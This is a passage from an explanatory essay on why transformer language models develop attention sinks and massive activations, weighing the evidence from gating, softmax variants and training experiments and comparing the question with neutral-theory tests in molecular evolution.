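Ran-Milo chooses the network's weights so that the score is 1 when the reading token is the trigger and the other token is anything but the start token, and 0 otherwise. In the example above, the trigger is at position 4, so A, B and the trigger each get an attention weight of 1/3 and the output is exactly right. At every other position, the attention weights and the output are all zero. ReLU networks that learned the task through training also had no sinks.

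The theorem therefore shows that the task requires a sink given softmax, not that the task alone does, much as San Marco needed spandrels only because its dome rests on arches. Ran-Milo's proof also covers any other attention mechanism in which the weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and adding a token never raises the weights of the others. Penalising attention to the first token changes neither property, so a network that needed to switch heads off might form an equivalent sink elsewhere.

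The relevance of this result to language models depends on how much they gain from heads that switch on and off. The theorem does not give the error below which sinks must appear, and a language model's average loss never comes close to zero. Still, if such heads lower the loss in a softmax network, the sinks that make them possible are adaptive, because training to reduce the loss favoured them.

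### Letting a head attend to nothing

One way to avoid the theorem's conditions is to add 1 to the denominator of the softmax, as Evan Miller suggested in 2023:

weight on token j = exp(zⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(zₖ)).

This is equivalent to adding an empty slot with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. If 100 tokens all have a score of −7, an ordinary softmax gives them a total weight of 1, while this version gives them 0.08. Adding the same constant to every score now changes the output, so the flat direction of the ordinary softmax disappears. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the new weights are the ordinary ones multiplied by a gate, S / (S + eᵇ), where S is the sum of the exponentials and *b* is the score of the empty slot. The gate is close to 0 when no token has a high score.

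Kaul and colleagues call the version with *b* = 0 softmax-1, and it is the modified softmax in their comparisons of Adam and SGD. They trained two GPT-2 models of 130 million parameters that differed only in the softmax. The first token received 46% of all attention with the ordinary softmax and 4% with softmax-1. Perplexity was 22.9 with the ordinary softmax and 22.7 with softmax-1, so the model predicted text no worse without sinks. They did not test this change by itself in larger models.

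Wang let each head learn its own *b*, as OpenAI's gpt-oss models do, and trained matched models of 10 million to 350 million parameters. At the largest size, the first token's share of attention fell from 11% to 0.7%, while the empty slot received 53%. In the much larger gpt-oss-20b, the slot receives 34% to 48%.

The gap between 11% and 53% suggests that the first token's share greatly understates how much of an ordinary network's attention has little effect. In Wang's standard model, the quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors in each head received 46% of the attention, compared with 13% in the model with the slot. So the standard model's heads seem to have spread unneeded attention over many tokens that contributed little.

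The empty slot lowered the loss by 0.0185 at 10 million parameters and by 0.0052, or about half a percent of perplexity, at 124 million. At 350 million, the three runs lowered it by 0.001, 0.027 and 0.003, which is too uneven to establish a trend. Wang suggests that larger networks get better at imitating an empty slot, so building one in helps them less. In that case, a sink worsens a softmax network's loss very little.

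### Gated attention

Zihan Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept the softmax and added a gate after it. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) describes the most effective version, which multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the reading token's vector. The attention weights still sum to one, but the gate can reduce the output to zero whatever the weights are, so the theorem no longer applies. The gate cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the language model Qwen3-Next now uses it.

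To remove the sink, the gate has to depend on the reading token. Wang also tried gates computed only from the value vector of the token being read. In a model of 124 million parameters, one such gate left 7.1% of the attention on the first token, compared with 6.0% in the standard model. The first token's value vector now had ordinary length, and the gate closed on it instead. Such a gate has the same value for a given token whichever token is reading it, so the head's attention still has to go somewhere when the head should add nothing to a particular reading token.

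Fesser and colleagues found that gating eliminated the do-nothing sinks in vision transformers but made broadcasting sinks more common. This fits the idea that the gate replaces sinks as a way to do nothing, but not as a way to broadcast information.

### The same network trained under different conditions

The most thorough experiments are in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026). (The first author is Shangwen Sun, not Mingjie Sun, who led the 2024 study of massive activations.) They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-style models from scratch, changing one thing at a time. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but their listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to 10 billion.

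Their sink ratio is the share of heads in which one token in the first half of a 64-token text receives, averaged over all reading positions, more than 30% of the attention. The table also gives the largest value in the residual stream, which shows whether massive activations formed.

| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
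| Normalise each layer's output as well as its input | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalise inputs only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replace normalisation with a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate from the current vector, one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate from the current vector, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Gate from the current vector, one for all heads | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
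| Fixed gate, one per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Gate from the token's position | 10.1 | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| Gate from the token's embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Heads of dimension 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Changing the normalisation reduced the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 41 but left many sinks, so sinks do not depend on massive activations. Gating removed nearly all the sinks, but only when the gate depended on the current vector and each head or channel had its own gate. This is expected if sinks serve to switch off individual heads depending on the text, because a fixed gate cannot respond to the text and a single gate for all the heads cannot switch off one head while leaving another on.

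Kim and colleagues offer another account of gating, based on how sinks develop during training. A large share of the gradient reaches the first token's value vector through the sink, and the gate weakens that flow. Gates may therefore remove sinks by interrupting their development rather than by making them unnecessary. But a fixed gate between 0 and 1 also weakens the flow, and the fixed gates of Sun and colleagues did not remove the sinks, although those gates may have stayed nearly open.

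Kim and colleagues prove that a gate shrinks the pattern that a sink imposes on a head's output. This is true of any gate with values between 0 and 1, so it does not explain why sinks in particular should disappear. In a gated model with 1 billion parameters, they did find that the gate weakened sinks more than other directions. After they rescaled each feature to the same spread, the directions most closely aligned with sinks kept 74% of their strength through the gate, and the least aligned kept 94.5%. Before the rescaling, both groups kept less than 5%, so the difference is fairly subtle.

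The loss appears to favour sinks in networks without a gate. Doubling the training tokens raised the sink ratio from 46.0% to 63.3%, and the two lowest learning rates gave fewer sinks and a worse perplexity than the baseline. The sink ratio is only loosely related to healthy optimisation, although Sun and colleagues treat it as a sign of it. When they kept the learning rate from falling near the end of training, the sink ratio rose to 56.8% while the perplexity worsened to 10.7.

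Head dimension matters because a head can single out a sink only if the sink's key vector is easy to separate from all the others, and small heads have little room for this. Models with heads of dimension 8 rarely had sinks, but their perplexity was also much worse, so it is hard to tell whether they lacked sinks because their heads were too small or because they learned less. When Sun and colleagues kept the total size constant, 16 heads of dimension 256 had a sink ratio of 52.1%, and 512 heads of dimension 8 had 11.0%.

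Sun and colleagues' results show that removing sinks doesn't cause a large loss of performance, at least for predicting ordinary web text, but they can't rule out a small one. They report perplexity to one decimal place, with no estimate of how much it varies between runs. Rounding alone can hide a difference of about 1%, which is more than Wang gained from an empty slot at 124 million parameters.

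### Training without short contexts

For the last row of the table, Sun and colleagues trained on the same text but counted the loss only at positions from 1,024 onwards, so the network never had to predict a token from a short context. The sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 13.0% with no change in perplexity. When they counted the loss at positions 1,024 to 5,120, which kept the number of counted positions nearly the same as in the baseline, the ratio was 8.0%. With short contexts included, changing the maximum length had little effect, and the ratio was between 42% and 46% at maximums of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens.

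Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are mainly a by-product of training on short contexts. They observe that, apart from the sink, heads with sinks attend mostly to nearby tokens, and suggest that the first token is a convenient place for these heads to put attention that would otherwise go to distant tokens.

However, every sink ratio was computed on 64-token texts, even for networks that were never trained to predict tokens before position 1,024. The low ratios show that these networks form few sinks on such short texts, but the networks may still use sinks on long ones.

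If the result holds on long texts too, it is compatible with Ran-Milo's theorem. The proof relies on sequences of two or three tokens, in which a head that must output zero has almost nowhere to put its attention. A network that never predicts from a short context is never in that situation. In a long text, a head can also get close to zero by spreading its attention evenly, because unrelated value vectors largely cancel out. The average of 64 unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 0.13, and the average of 4,096 about 0.016. The training data would then help determine whether the loss favours sinks, even in a softmax network with no gate. Measuring the attention of these networks on texts of several thousand tokens would show whether their heads spread it out.

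## Whether massive activations are by-products or working parts

Training can produce attention sinks without massive activations, but in most large language models the same tokens have both. Trained models depend on massive activations, but only as constants. LLaMA2-7B fails when they are set to zero and works normally when they are fixed at their averages. Researchers disagree about whether these constants grew because they reduced the loss, or grew for other reasons and the network then came to depend on them.

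### A constant that attention can use

Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who ran that experiment, think the constants help attention. They split the output of an attention layer in LLaMA2-7B into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. The first part was nearly the same at every reading token and in different texts, so in effect it adds a fixed vector, called a bias, to the layer's output.

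To test whether networks grow massive activations to get this bias, they gave each attention head of a GPT-2 model an extra key vector and value vector. These vectors belong to no token, and training adjusts them like any other weights. The model performed as well as an ordinary GPT-2 but had no massive activations. Another GPT-2, which had a special token at the start of every text instead of the extra vectors, performed equally well but still had massive activations.

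The natural interpretation is that having something constant to attend to lowers the loss, and that massive activations are one way of providing it. But the test used only a small GPT-2, and it doesn't explain why the values are so large. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 entries, one of size M and the others of size 0.5. If M is 100, that entry accounts for 91% of the vector's squared length, and if M is 1,000, for 99.9%. After normalisation, the next layer receives almost the same vector whether M is 1,000 or 2,500. A head's use of a constant could therefore explain a value of a few hundred, but not one of several thousand.

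Shangwen Sun and colleagues traced how massive activations arise in LLaMA2-7B. Its feed-forward layers multiply two projections of their input, so their output can grow quadratically. In one early layer, a few channels respond very strongly to a single direction in the input, and their output grows with the square of the input's component along it. The first token's vector reliably points in that direction because the token can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers transform it the same way in every text. In seven LLaMA and Qwen models, at least 98% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

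This squaring makes massive activations larger, but they also form without it. Models with a single linear layer in place of each feed-forward layer still reached values of 688, and models with only attention layers reached 637.

The values then stay in the residual stream until one or a few late layers write values of similar size and opposite sign. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) points out that most explanations cover how massive activations start but not why the layers in between leave them there when they could subtract them.

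### How a sink can enlarge an activation

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, explain the size by looking at training rather than at the network's output. When later tokens attend to the first token, its value vector contributes to all their outputs. The gradient travels back along the same routes, with the same weights:

gradient at value vector s = Σₜ (attention from t to s) × (gradient at the head's output for t).

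If 1,000 later tokens each put half of their attention on the first token, and their gradients have size 1 and point the same way, the first token's value vector receives a gradient of 500. A token that gets 0.1% of the attention from each receives a gradient of 1. If the gradients point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the first token's gradient is about 16. Chen and colleagues call this concentration of gradient on the first token a gradient sink. They found it in models they trained themselves and in four already trained models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens.

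The gradient then passes back through normalisation, which divides it by the root mean square of the token's vector, ignoring learned factors. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations of about 2,557 and 1,507 among 4,096 channels give a root mean square of about 46. These activations reduce the gradient that reaches earlier layers by a factor of about 46, while barely changing what the next layer computes.

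If massive activations grow in response to these gradients, weakening the gradients should shrink them. Chen and colleagues tested this with a change they call V-scale, which multiplies each value vector *v* by

|v|² / (|v|² + C),

where C is a learned constant. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so V-scale affects them most. If |v|² is a ninth of C, the vector shrinks to a tenth of its length, and so does most of the gradient passing back through it. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the typical gradient at the first token fell from 40 times the average of its neighbours to 5.6 times. The sinks remained, but the first token's activations became much smaller.

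V-scale changes the network's output as well as its gradients, so the team also trained a version that left the value vectors alone and changed only the gradients. The activations shrank by a similar amount and substantial sinks remained. This control is the best evidence that the activations' size comes from the training process. The team compared test scores only for full V-scale, at 1 billion parameters. That model scored 51.3% on one standard test, against the baseline's 51.6%, and 71.6% on a task that requires finding several facts in 2,048 tokens of text, against the baseline's 65.0%.

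Chen and colleagues call massive activations "adaptive regulators", which suggests that they exist to control the gradient. But the loss depends on the network's output, and the size of a vector that the next layer normalises hardly affects that output. The loss therefore can't favour a large activation for damping gradients, even if the damping makes training more stable. The effect may instead be mechanical, as with batch normalisation, where each gradient step lengthens a weight vector and so makes later steps turn it less. The control experiment also fits a simpler explanation, in which the large gradients push the activations up and the damping is a side effect.

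### Seeds, weight decay and Adam

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) tracked massive activations through training. They trained models with 51 million to 380 million parameters and examined checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Training consistently produces massive activations, but chance determines which channels carry them. In three copies of Pythia-410m trained with different random seeds, the three largest channels at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in the first, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The channels become fixed early in training. The first copy's eventual top three were already the top three at about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest channel changed from 221 to 308 to 207, where it stayed from about step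 5,000.

Weight decay limits how large the winner gets. McClendon and colleagues repeated training from a checkpoint near the peak with decay coefficients λ between 0.05 and 0.4, and the peak size fell roughly as 1/√λ. This is expected if the outward push on an activation of size *m* weakens as *c*/*m* while decay pulls it back in proportion to λ*m*. Growth then stops when the two balance, at m = √(c/λ). The team chose the form of the push to fit this experiment, so the fit alone is weak support. But a push of *c*/*m* also implies that the size grows as the square root of the number of steps, and the weights feeding the channel did grow that way before the peak. In the 7-billion-parameter models of Shangwen Sun and colleagues, removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275 and slightly worsened perplexity, from 10.1 to 10.4.

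The activation later declines, and weight decay doesn't fully explain this. In the 51-million-parameter model, the weights that write to the channel kept growing while the activation shrank, and the team could not identify why.

McClendon and colleagues also compared how fast the gradient would enlarge the weights behind the large channels, as a fraction of their size, with how fast weight decay shrinks them. The decay rate in Pythia is 0.01, and the learning rate multiplies both effects, so a channel can grow only if its gradient rate exceeds 0.01. The raw gradient gave a rate of about 0.0001, which is too small. When they divided each weight's gradient by the gradient's typical size, as Adam does, the rate rose above 0.01 for the large channels and stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones.

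By this measure, massive activations in Pythia survive because of Adam. The raw push is in the same direction, however, so keeping the channels large does lower the loss slightly, and Adam turns this weak push into a strong one. The estimate is approximate because it reconstructs Adam's rescaling from gradients on 200 batches of Wikipedia text instead of using the optimizer's own averages. The same measurement also did not predict which large channels would survive to the end of training.

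Another experiment tested whether training maintains the values. The team zeroed the weights that write the largest activation in the 51-million-parameter model and resumed training for 200 to 300 steps, and the activation grew back. When they enlarged it instead, it shrank. Training removed a similar share of the excess, 71% and 73%, whether they enlarged the top 16 channels together or one channel by an equivalent amount. Training therefore seems to control the overall size of the sink token's vector, as the gradient-sink account predicts, rather than any particular channel. Like evidence of purifying selection, regrowth shows what is maintained now, which may differ from what first produced the activation.

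### Which causes which

In the gradient-sink account, sinks cause massive activations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, argue that massive activations cause sinks. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector looks ordinary until layer 7, whose feed-forward step enlarges it several hundred times, and strong sinks appear in layer 8. They conclude that the massive activation collapses this vector into a fixed direction, which then attracts attention, and that sinks are not an artefact of softmax.

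The order of the layers is good evidence of how the finished network computes, but weak evidence of which structure formed first during training. Shi and colleagues also report a sink in layer 7's own attention, which runs before the feed-forward step that creates the massive activation. The conclusion about softmax is hard to reconcile with Kaul and colleagues' experiment, in which changing only the softmax nearly removed the sink.

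Whether massive activations are by-products or working parts depends on the model, according to *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026). Li overwrote the three largest-valued channels at every layer of three trained models, then measured the loss and the attention on the first token.

| Model | Attention on first token: before | After | Loss: before | After |
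|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

In Llama-3-8B, the sink collapsed along with the channels, and the final loss was higher than the 11.8 expected from guessing uniformly among its 128,256 tokens. In GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, the sink stayed but the loss still rose sharply, so those networks use the channels for something besides sinks. Overwriting three random channels raised the loss by at most 0.18.

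Li used only eight sequences. The method also overwrites each channel at every token, so some of the damage may come from losing ordinary information stored there. The Pythia result differs somewhat from that of McClendon and colleagues, who removed the same three channels at an earlier checkpoint and found that attention to the first token fell by 0.08.

Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations and attention sinks do not require each other, and that they occur together because of how designers arrange normalisation. Their strongest evidence is that changing the normalisation removes massive activations but leaves the attention sinks.

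These positions are partly compatible. V-scale also produced sinks without massive activations, so Chen and colleagues agree that sinks can exist alone. In an ordinary transformer, a weak sink could enlarge the first token's activations during training, and the larger activations could then strengthen the sink by making the token easier for heads to find. This loop would have no single cause, and changing either half, or the normalisation that connects them, would break it.

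### The damage from removing them

Removing a single weight can be as harmful as removing the activations. Mingjie Sun and colleagues report that Olga Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) and Zhao and colleagues (2023) found unusually large weights in the normalisation layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B. Setting these weights to zero caused a catastrophic drop in performance. The one in LLaMA2-13B belongs to channel 2100, which also carries a massive activation.

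Mengxia Yu and colleagues later reported that removing one weight, which they called a super weight, can destroy a language model's ability to produce sensible text. This is plausible because Shangwen Sun and colleagues had traced the channels with massive activations to a few very large weights in one early layer. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result for mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of many feed-forward networks. In these models, the massive activations come from a small number of "super experts".

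*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared zeroing the largest activations with zeroing random ones. In a small GPT trained on Shakespeare, zeroing the top four cut accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, while zeroing four random ones left it at 63.7%. In Pythia-160M, zeroing the top six cut accuracy from 41.2% to 21.1%. But *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that suppressing massive activations does not harm every model.

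Much of the damage may come from how sudden the change is. Before each attention layer, starting at the layer where the massive activation appears, Shi and colleagues blanked out the first token's channels with the largest normalisation factors. Blanking 10% to 70% of the channels slightly improved Qwen3-4B's average score on five tests, from 64.4 to between 64.6 and 64.9. Blanking all of them cut it to 37.9. But when the team fine-tuned the model with all the channels blanked, it scored 62.2, close to its original score. The network could adjust to losing the first token's contribution, much as intron-free yeast recovered once the experimenters weakened the switches of two genes. The sink may have moved to another token during fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that the model can do without sinks.

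Fahradyan and colleagues also propose a benefit beyond attention. A network with ReLU neurons changes its behaviour abruptly where a neuron switches on or off. A large constant in the input moves most neurons far from their switching points, so a small change to the input is less likely to flip them. They found that resistance to adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, rose during training along with the largest activations. In the small GPT, zeroing the top four activations reduced the share of predictions that survived such an attack from 59% to 2%.

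Ordinary training doesn't include adversarial examples, so the loss can't have favoured large activations for protecting against them. The protection could be real without explaining why the activations exist.

### Whether this is exaptation

The constant effect of massive activations on attention and their extreme size may have different histories. The constant effect is probably adaptive, because the loss seems to favour a constant that heads can attend to, at least in a softmax network without another way to get one. The extreme size looks incidental, because weight decay and Adam largely determine it and networks without it perform just as well. Massive activations would count as an exaptation only if the large values appeared before heads began to use them, and whether they did is still an open question.

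Two studies of Pythia-410m come close to dating both. McClendon and colleagues found that the winning channels settled at about step 4,000. Li measured how strongly sink heads limit the temporary growth of differences between tokens when attention acts repeatedly. This effect reached half its final strength after 8.4 billion tokens, which is also about step 4,000. In 95% of the heads with the effect, the sink formed no later than the effect. The studies measured different things, and their checkpoints are too far apart to show the order of events within a few thousand steps of each other.

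Saving many checkpoints in the first 5,000 steps of a training run could show whether the activation grows large before the network depends on it. At each checkpoint, researchers would record the largest activation, the attention on the first token and the rise in loss when the activation is set to zero. If the activation reached 100 while removing it was still harmless, and the harm appeared only later, this would be exaptation. If the harm grew with the activation from the start, the loss probably favoured it all along.

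Networks without attention give some indirect support for exaptation. Fahradyan and colleagues also found massive activations in ResNet18, an image classifier, and in a simple network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Neither has attention heads, so large activations can arise without attention sinks. Transformers may also tend to develop these activations and use them in attention, but a network without attention can't show when that use began.

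## Null models: what would appear without selection

If selection or the loss produced a structure, the structure would otherwise be missing or different. A null model makes this testable by predicting what would appear if selection or the loss had no effect on the structure. For example, a null model in which a residual stream has no preferred axes predicts a kurtosis of 3. Geneticists have used null models for DNA sequences for half a century, most of them based on the neutral theory of molecular evolution, which Motoo Kimura proposed in 1968.

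### The neutral theory

Two observations supported the theory. First, species contain a great deal of genetic variation. According to *Molecular Population Genetics*, early surveys of fruit flies found more than one version of the protein for 43% of the genes examined, far more than geneticists had predicted. Second, proteins change at a roughly constant rate over millions of years, which would be odd if adaptation drove the changes, because bodies do not evolve at a constant rate. Kimura's explanation was that most of this variation is neutral. Neutral changes accumulate at the mutation rate, so a steady mutation rate gives a steady rate of change.

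*Pervasive Natural Selection in the Drosophila Genome?* divides the neutral theory into three claims that can be tested separately: nearly all new mutations are either neutral or strongly harmful, most fixed differences between species are neutral, and selection at one site has a negligible effect on neutral variants nearby. The theory includes purifying selection and is compatible with selection having shaped eyes or wings.

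Tomoko Ohta extended the theory in the 1970s by arguing that many mutations are slightly harmful, so their fate depends on Ne. Marino and colleagues relied on this reasoning when they used dN/dS to measure drift. *Half a Century of Controversy* (Galtier 2024) reports extensive evidence for Ohta's argument in plants and animals.

### Comparing silent and protein-changing differences

Silent sites exist because cells read a gene in groups of three DNA letters, and most amino acids correspond to more than one group. They are a convenient null model because they are in the same gene as the protein-changing sites and have the same history and roughly the same mutation rate.

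A gene for a protein of 300 amino acids has 900 positions. About three quarters of random changes would alter the protein, so it has roughly 675 protein-changing sites and 225 silent ones. Suppose two species differ at 15 of the former and 20 of the latter. The proportions are 2.2% and 8.9%, and their ratio is 0.25. Some positions will have changed more than once, which hides the earlier change, and a standard correction for this is

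d = −¾ ln(1 − 4p/3),

where *p* is the observed proportion. It gives dN = 0.0226 for the protein-changing sites and dS = 0.0946 for the silent ones, so dN/dS is 0.24.

If protein changes had no effect on fitness, the ratio would be about 1 and the gene would have about 60 protein-changing differences instead of 15, so purifying selection has evidently removed about three quarters of them. A ratio clearly above 1 means protein changes became fixed more often than neutral ones, which requires positive selection.

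The ratio is an average over the whole gene, so it can hide a lot of adaptation. If a tenth of the protein-changing sites evolve at three times the silent rate and the rest evolve at a tenth of the silent rate, the ratio is 0.39, which looks like ordinary purifying selection.

### The McDonald–Kreitman test

In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman developed a way to detect adaptation in genes by comparing differences between species with variation within species. They used it on *Adh*, which encodes an enzyme that breaks down alcohol, in three species of fruit fly.

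| | Protein-changing | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between species | 7 | 17 |
| Variable within a species | 2 | 42 |

Under the neutral theory, the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations should be about the same among fixed changes as among those still variable, because neutral mutations supply both groups and strongly harmful ones contribute to neither. The observed ratios are 0.41 for fixed changes and 0.05 for variable ones. Under the neutral theory, chance would produce such a large excess of fixed protein changes less than 1% of the time. Beneficial mutations would explain the excess, because they spread quickly and so are rarely observed while still variable.

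The same numbers give an estimate of the fraction of fixed protein changes that were adaptive. If all had been neutral, the 17 fixed silent changes would have come with about 17 × 2/42, or 0.8, protein-changing ones. There are 7, so selection presumably fixed about 6.2 of them, or 88%. In general,

adaptive fraction = 1 − (Ds × Pn) / (Dn × Ps),

where D counts fixed differences, P counts variable sites, and *n* and *s* mark protein-changing and silent changes. The estimate for *Adh* is imprecise because it depends on only two variable protein-changing sites. With four, it would be 77%. Galtier reports that estimates for other species and sets of genes range from nearly zero to about 90%, partly because researchers analysed different genes with different methods.

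### When the null model is wrong

Silent sites may not be neutral. Cells use some codes for an amino acid more efficiently than others, and Galtier notes that selection favours particular codes in the most active genes of bacteria and yeasts. *Loss-of-function mutations are main drivers of adaptations during short-term evolution* cites a study in which three quarters of silent mutations significantly reduced fitness, and their effects were similar overall to those of protein-changing mutations. Other geneticists dispute that result. If it held generally, silent and protein-changing mutations should accumulate at similar rates, but in most genes the protein-changing ones accumulate much more slowly.

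Changes in population size can also bias the McDonald–Kreitman test. Suppose every protein-changing mutation lowers fitness by 0.00001. If two species diverged while their effective population sizes were 10,000, these mutations would have become fixed 81% as often as neutral ones. If one species later grew to an effective size of a million and stayed there, its protein-changing diversity would fall to about 5% of the neutral level. The test would then estimate an adaptive fraction of 94%, although no mutation was beneficial. The test can also underestimate the adaptive fraction when slightly harmful variants are common within a species but rarely become fixed.

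Linked selection is a third complication. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so a beneficial variant carries its neighbours along as it spreads, and selection against a harmful variant removes its neighbours too. Both processes reduce neutral diversity. This may help explain why species with enormous populations are not much more diverse than others, even though neutral diversity should grow in proportion to Ne. Corbett-Detig, Hartl and Sackton (2015), in *Natural Selection Constrains Neutral Diversity across A Wide Range of Species*, tested this idea, relying on the expectation that linked selection removes more diversity where reproduction reshuffles DNA less. They concluded that it limits diversity in many species. Galtier cautions that repeated population crashes can produce similar patterns. Linked selection reduces neutral diversity at silent and protein-changing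 sites in a gene together, so it is a bigger problem for tests based on the amount of diversity than for the McDonald–Kreitman test.

A null model can also fail because it omits a non-selective force. The share of G and C in human DNA ranges from about 30% to 60% across stretches of 100,000 letters. Mammals and birds have this patchiness but fish and amphibians do not, so some biologists explained it as an adaptation to warm blood. The idea seemed to gain support when researchers found that, within species, G and C variants were more common than A and T variants, as if selection favoured them.

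According to Galtier, the explanation turned out to be GC-biased gene conversion. An individual that inherits G or C from one parent and A or T from the other passes on the G or C version slightly more than half the time, because the way chromosomes exchange DNA is biased. If the share is 50.05%, the variant spreads about as fast as if it raised fitness by 0.1%, although it does not benefit the organism. Like selection, the effect weakens when drift is strong. Adam's bias toward certain axes is similarly systematic, so a researcher whose null model contained only random noise would mistake it for an effect of the loss.

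Even a correctly identified beneficial mutation may not make a protein better than it was in the distant past. *Estimating the proportion of beneficial mutations that are not adaptive in mammals* argues that many beneficial mutations restore functions that earlier harmful mutations had damaged. Selection favoured these repairs, so they are adaptive in origin.

### The neutralist–selectionist dispute

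Andrew Kern and Matthew Hahn reopened the debate in *The Neutral Theory in Light of Natural Selection* (2018). They argued that genome-scale data gave firm grounds for rejecting neutral theory as a universal account, citing evidence of widespread adaptive changes and the effects of linked selection on diversity. They believed geneticists needed a theory that gave selection a larger role from the start.

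Jeffrey Jensen and colleagues, including Michael Lynch, replied in 2019 that the core ideas of Kimura and Ohta were correct. They argued that the theory had always included purifying selection, so evidence that selection removes harmful mutations and some of the diversity around them does not count against it. They also argued that researchers must account for population history before attributing a pattern to positive selection. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* adds that widespread linked selection would lower Ne, making it harder for selection to remove slightly harmful mutations.

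The two sides partly disagree about what the neutral theory means. De Jong, van Oosterhout and colleagues point out that different versions of it coexist and that many of the tested predictions fit both neutralist and selectionist views. The fruit fly data contradict the theory if it means that adaptive protein changes are negligible, but are compatible with it if it means that a model of mutation, drift and purifying selection is the right starting point for explaining DNA. Galtier similarly writes that research on protein evolution has refuted the claim that most observable changes are neutral but has also demonstrated the importance of drift. He suggests that a researcher's choice of organism may matter too, since drift has little effect in fruit flies and microbes but a large effect in big vertebrates.

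### Adaptation that looks neutral

Song, Jianzhi Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Adaptive tracking with antagonistic pleiotropy results in seemingly neutral molecular evolution* that a dN/dS ratio below 1 could be compatible with constant adaptation. They started from experiments that measured the fitness effects of many mutations, including a data set covering 21 genes. About 1% of protein-changing mutations were beneficial. At an effective population size of 10 million, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% becomes fixed 40,000 times as often as a neutral one. If 1% of protein-changing mutations were like this, dN/dS would be at least 400, but comparisons between species nearly always give values below 1.

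Their explanation is that environments change before most beneficial mutations become fixed, and that a mutation that helps in one environment often does harm in the next, a trade-off called antagonistic pleiotropy. Suppose 1% of a population carries a variant with a 1% advantage. After 200 generations, about 7% carry it. If the environment then changes and the variant becomes 2% worse than the alternative, its share falls to about 0.1% after another 200 generations. These reversals don't affect neutral mutations, which continue to accumulate at their usual rate.

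Chen and Zhang (2020), in *Antagonistic pleiotropy conceals molecular adaptations in changing environments*, had tested two changing environments in yeast and found signs of such trade-offs in one. Song and colleagues tested ten, each rotating through ten growth media, with 12 replicate populations evolving for about 800 generations. They counted a mutation as beneficial if the same gene had mutated in at least two of the 12 replicates. To check this rule, they scattered the same number of mutations at random as a null model and estimated that about 10% of the mutations they called beneficial were false positives. Populations in changing environments had a lower dN/dS and a smaller share of beneficial mutations than populations in constant ones. The difference was statistically significant in only five of the ten comparisons, but clear when the team combined them.

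In published comments, the paper's reviewers objected that the 21 genes were all non-essential, which might exaggerate the share of beneficial mutations. Song and colleagues replied that fewer than 20% of yeast genes are essential, and that assuming a tenfold lower rate of beneficial mutations did not change their conclusion. The reviewers also objected that beneficial mutations will become fixed if environments change too slowly and will hardly spread if they change too quickly. How often natural environments change at the right speed is an open question, so the experiments show that the mechanism works but not how much of natural evolution it explains.

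If the model is right, beneficial mutations are common, contrary to Kimura's first claim, but most fixed differences are still neutral. A low dN/dS would then show that few adaptive changes lasted, even if many occurred.

### Untrained networks and shuffled labels

The simplest null model for a trained network is the same network with random weights. Researchers have used it to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding interpretable features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large set of directions, called latents, using only a few at a time. Researchers often ask a language model to describe the text that activates a latent, then test whether the description predicts where else the latent will be active. Accurate predictions seem to suggest that the network being studied learned the concept described.

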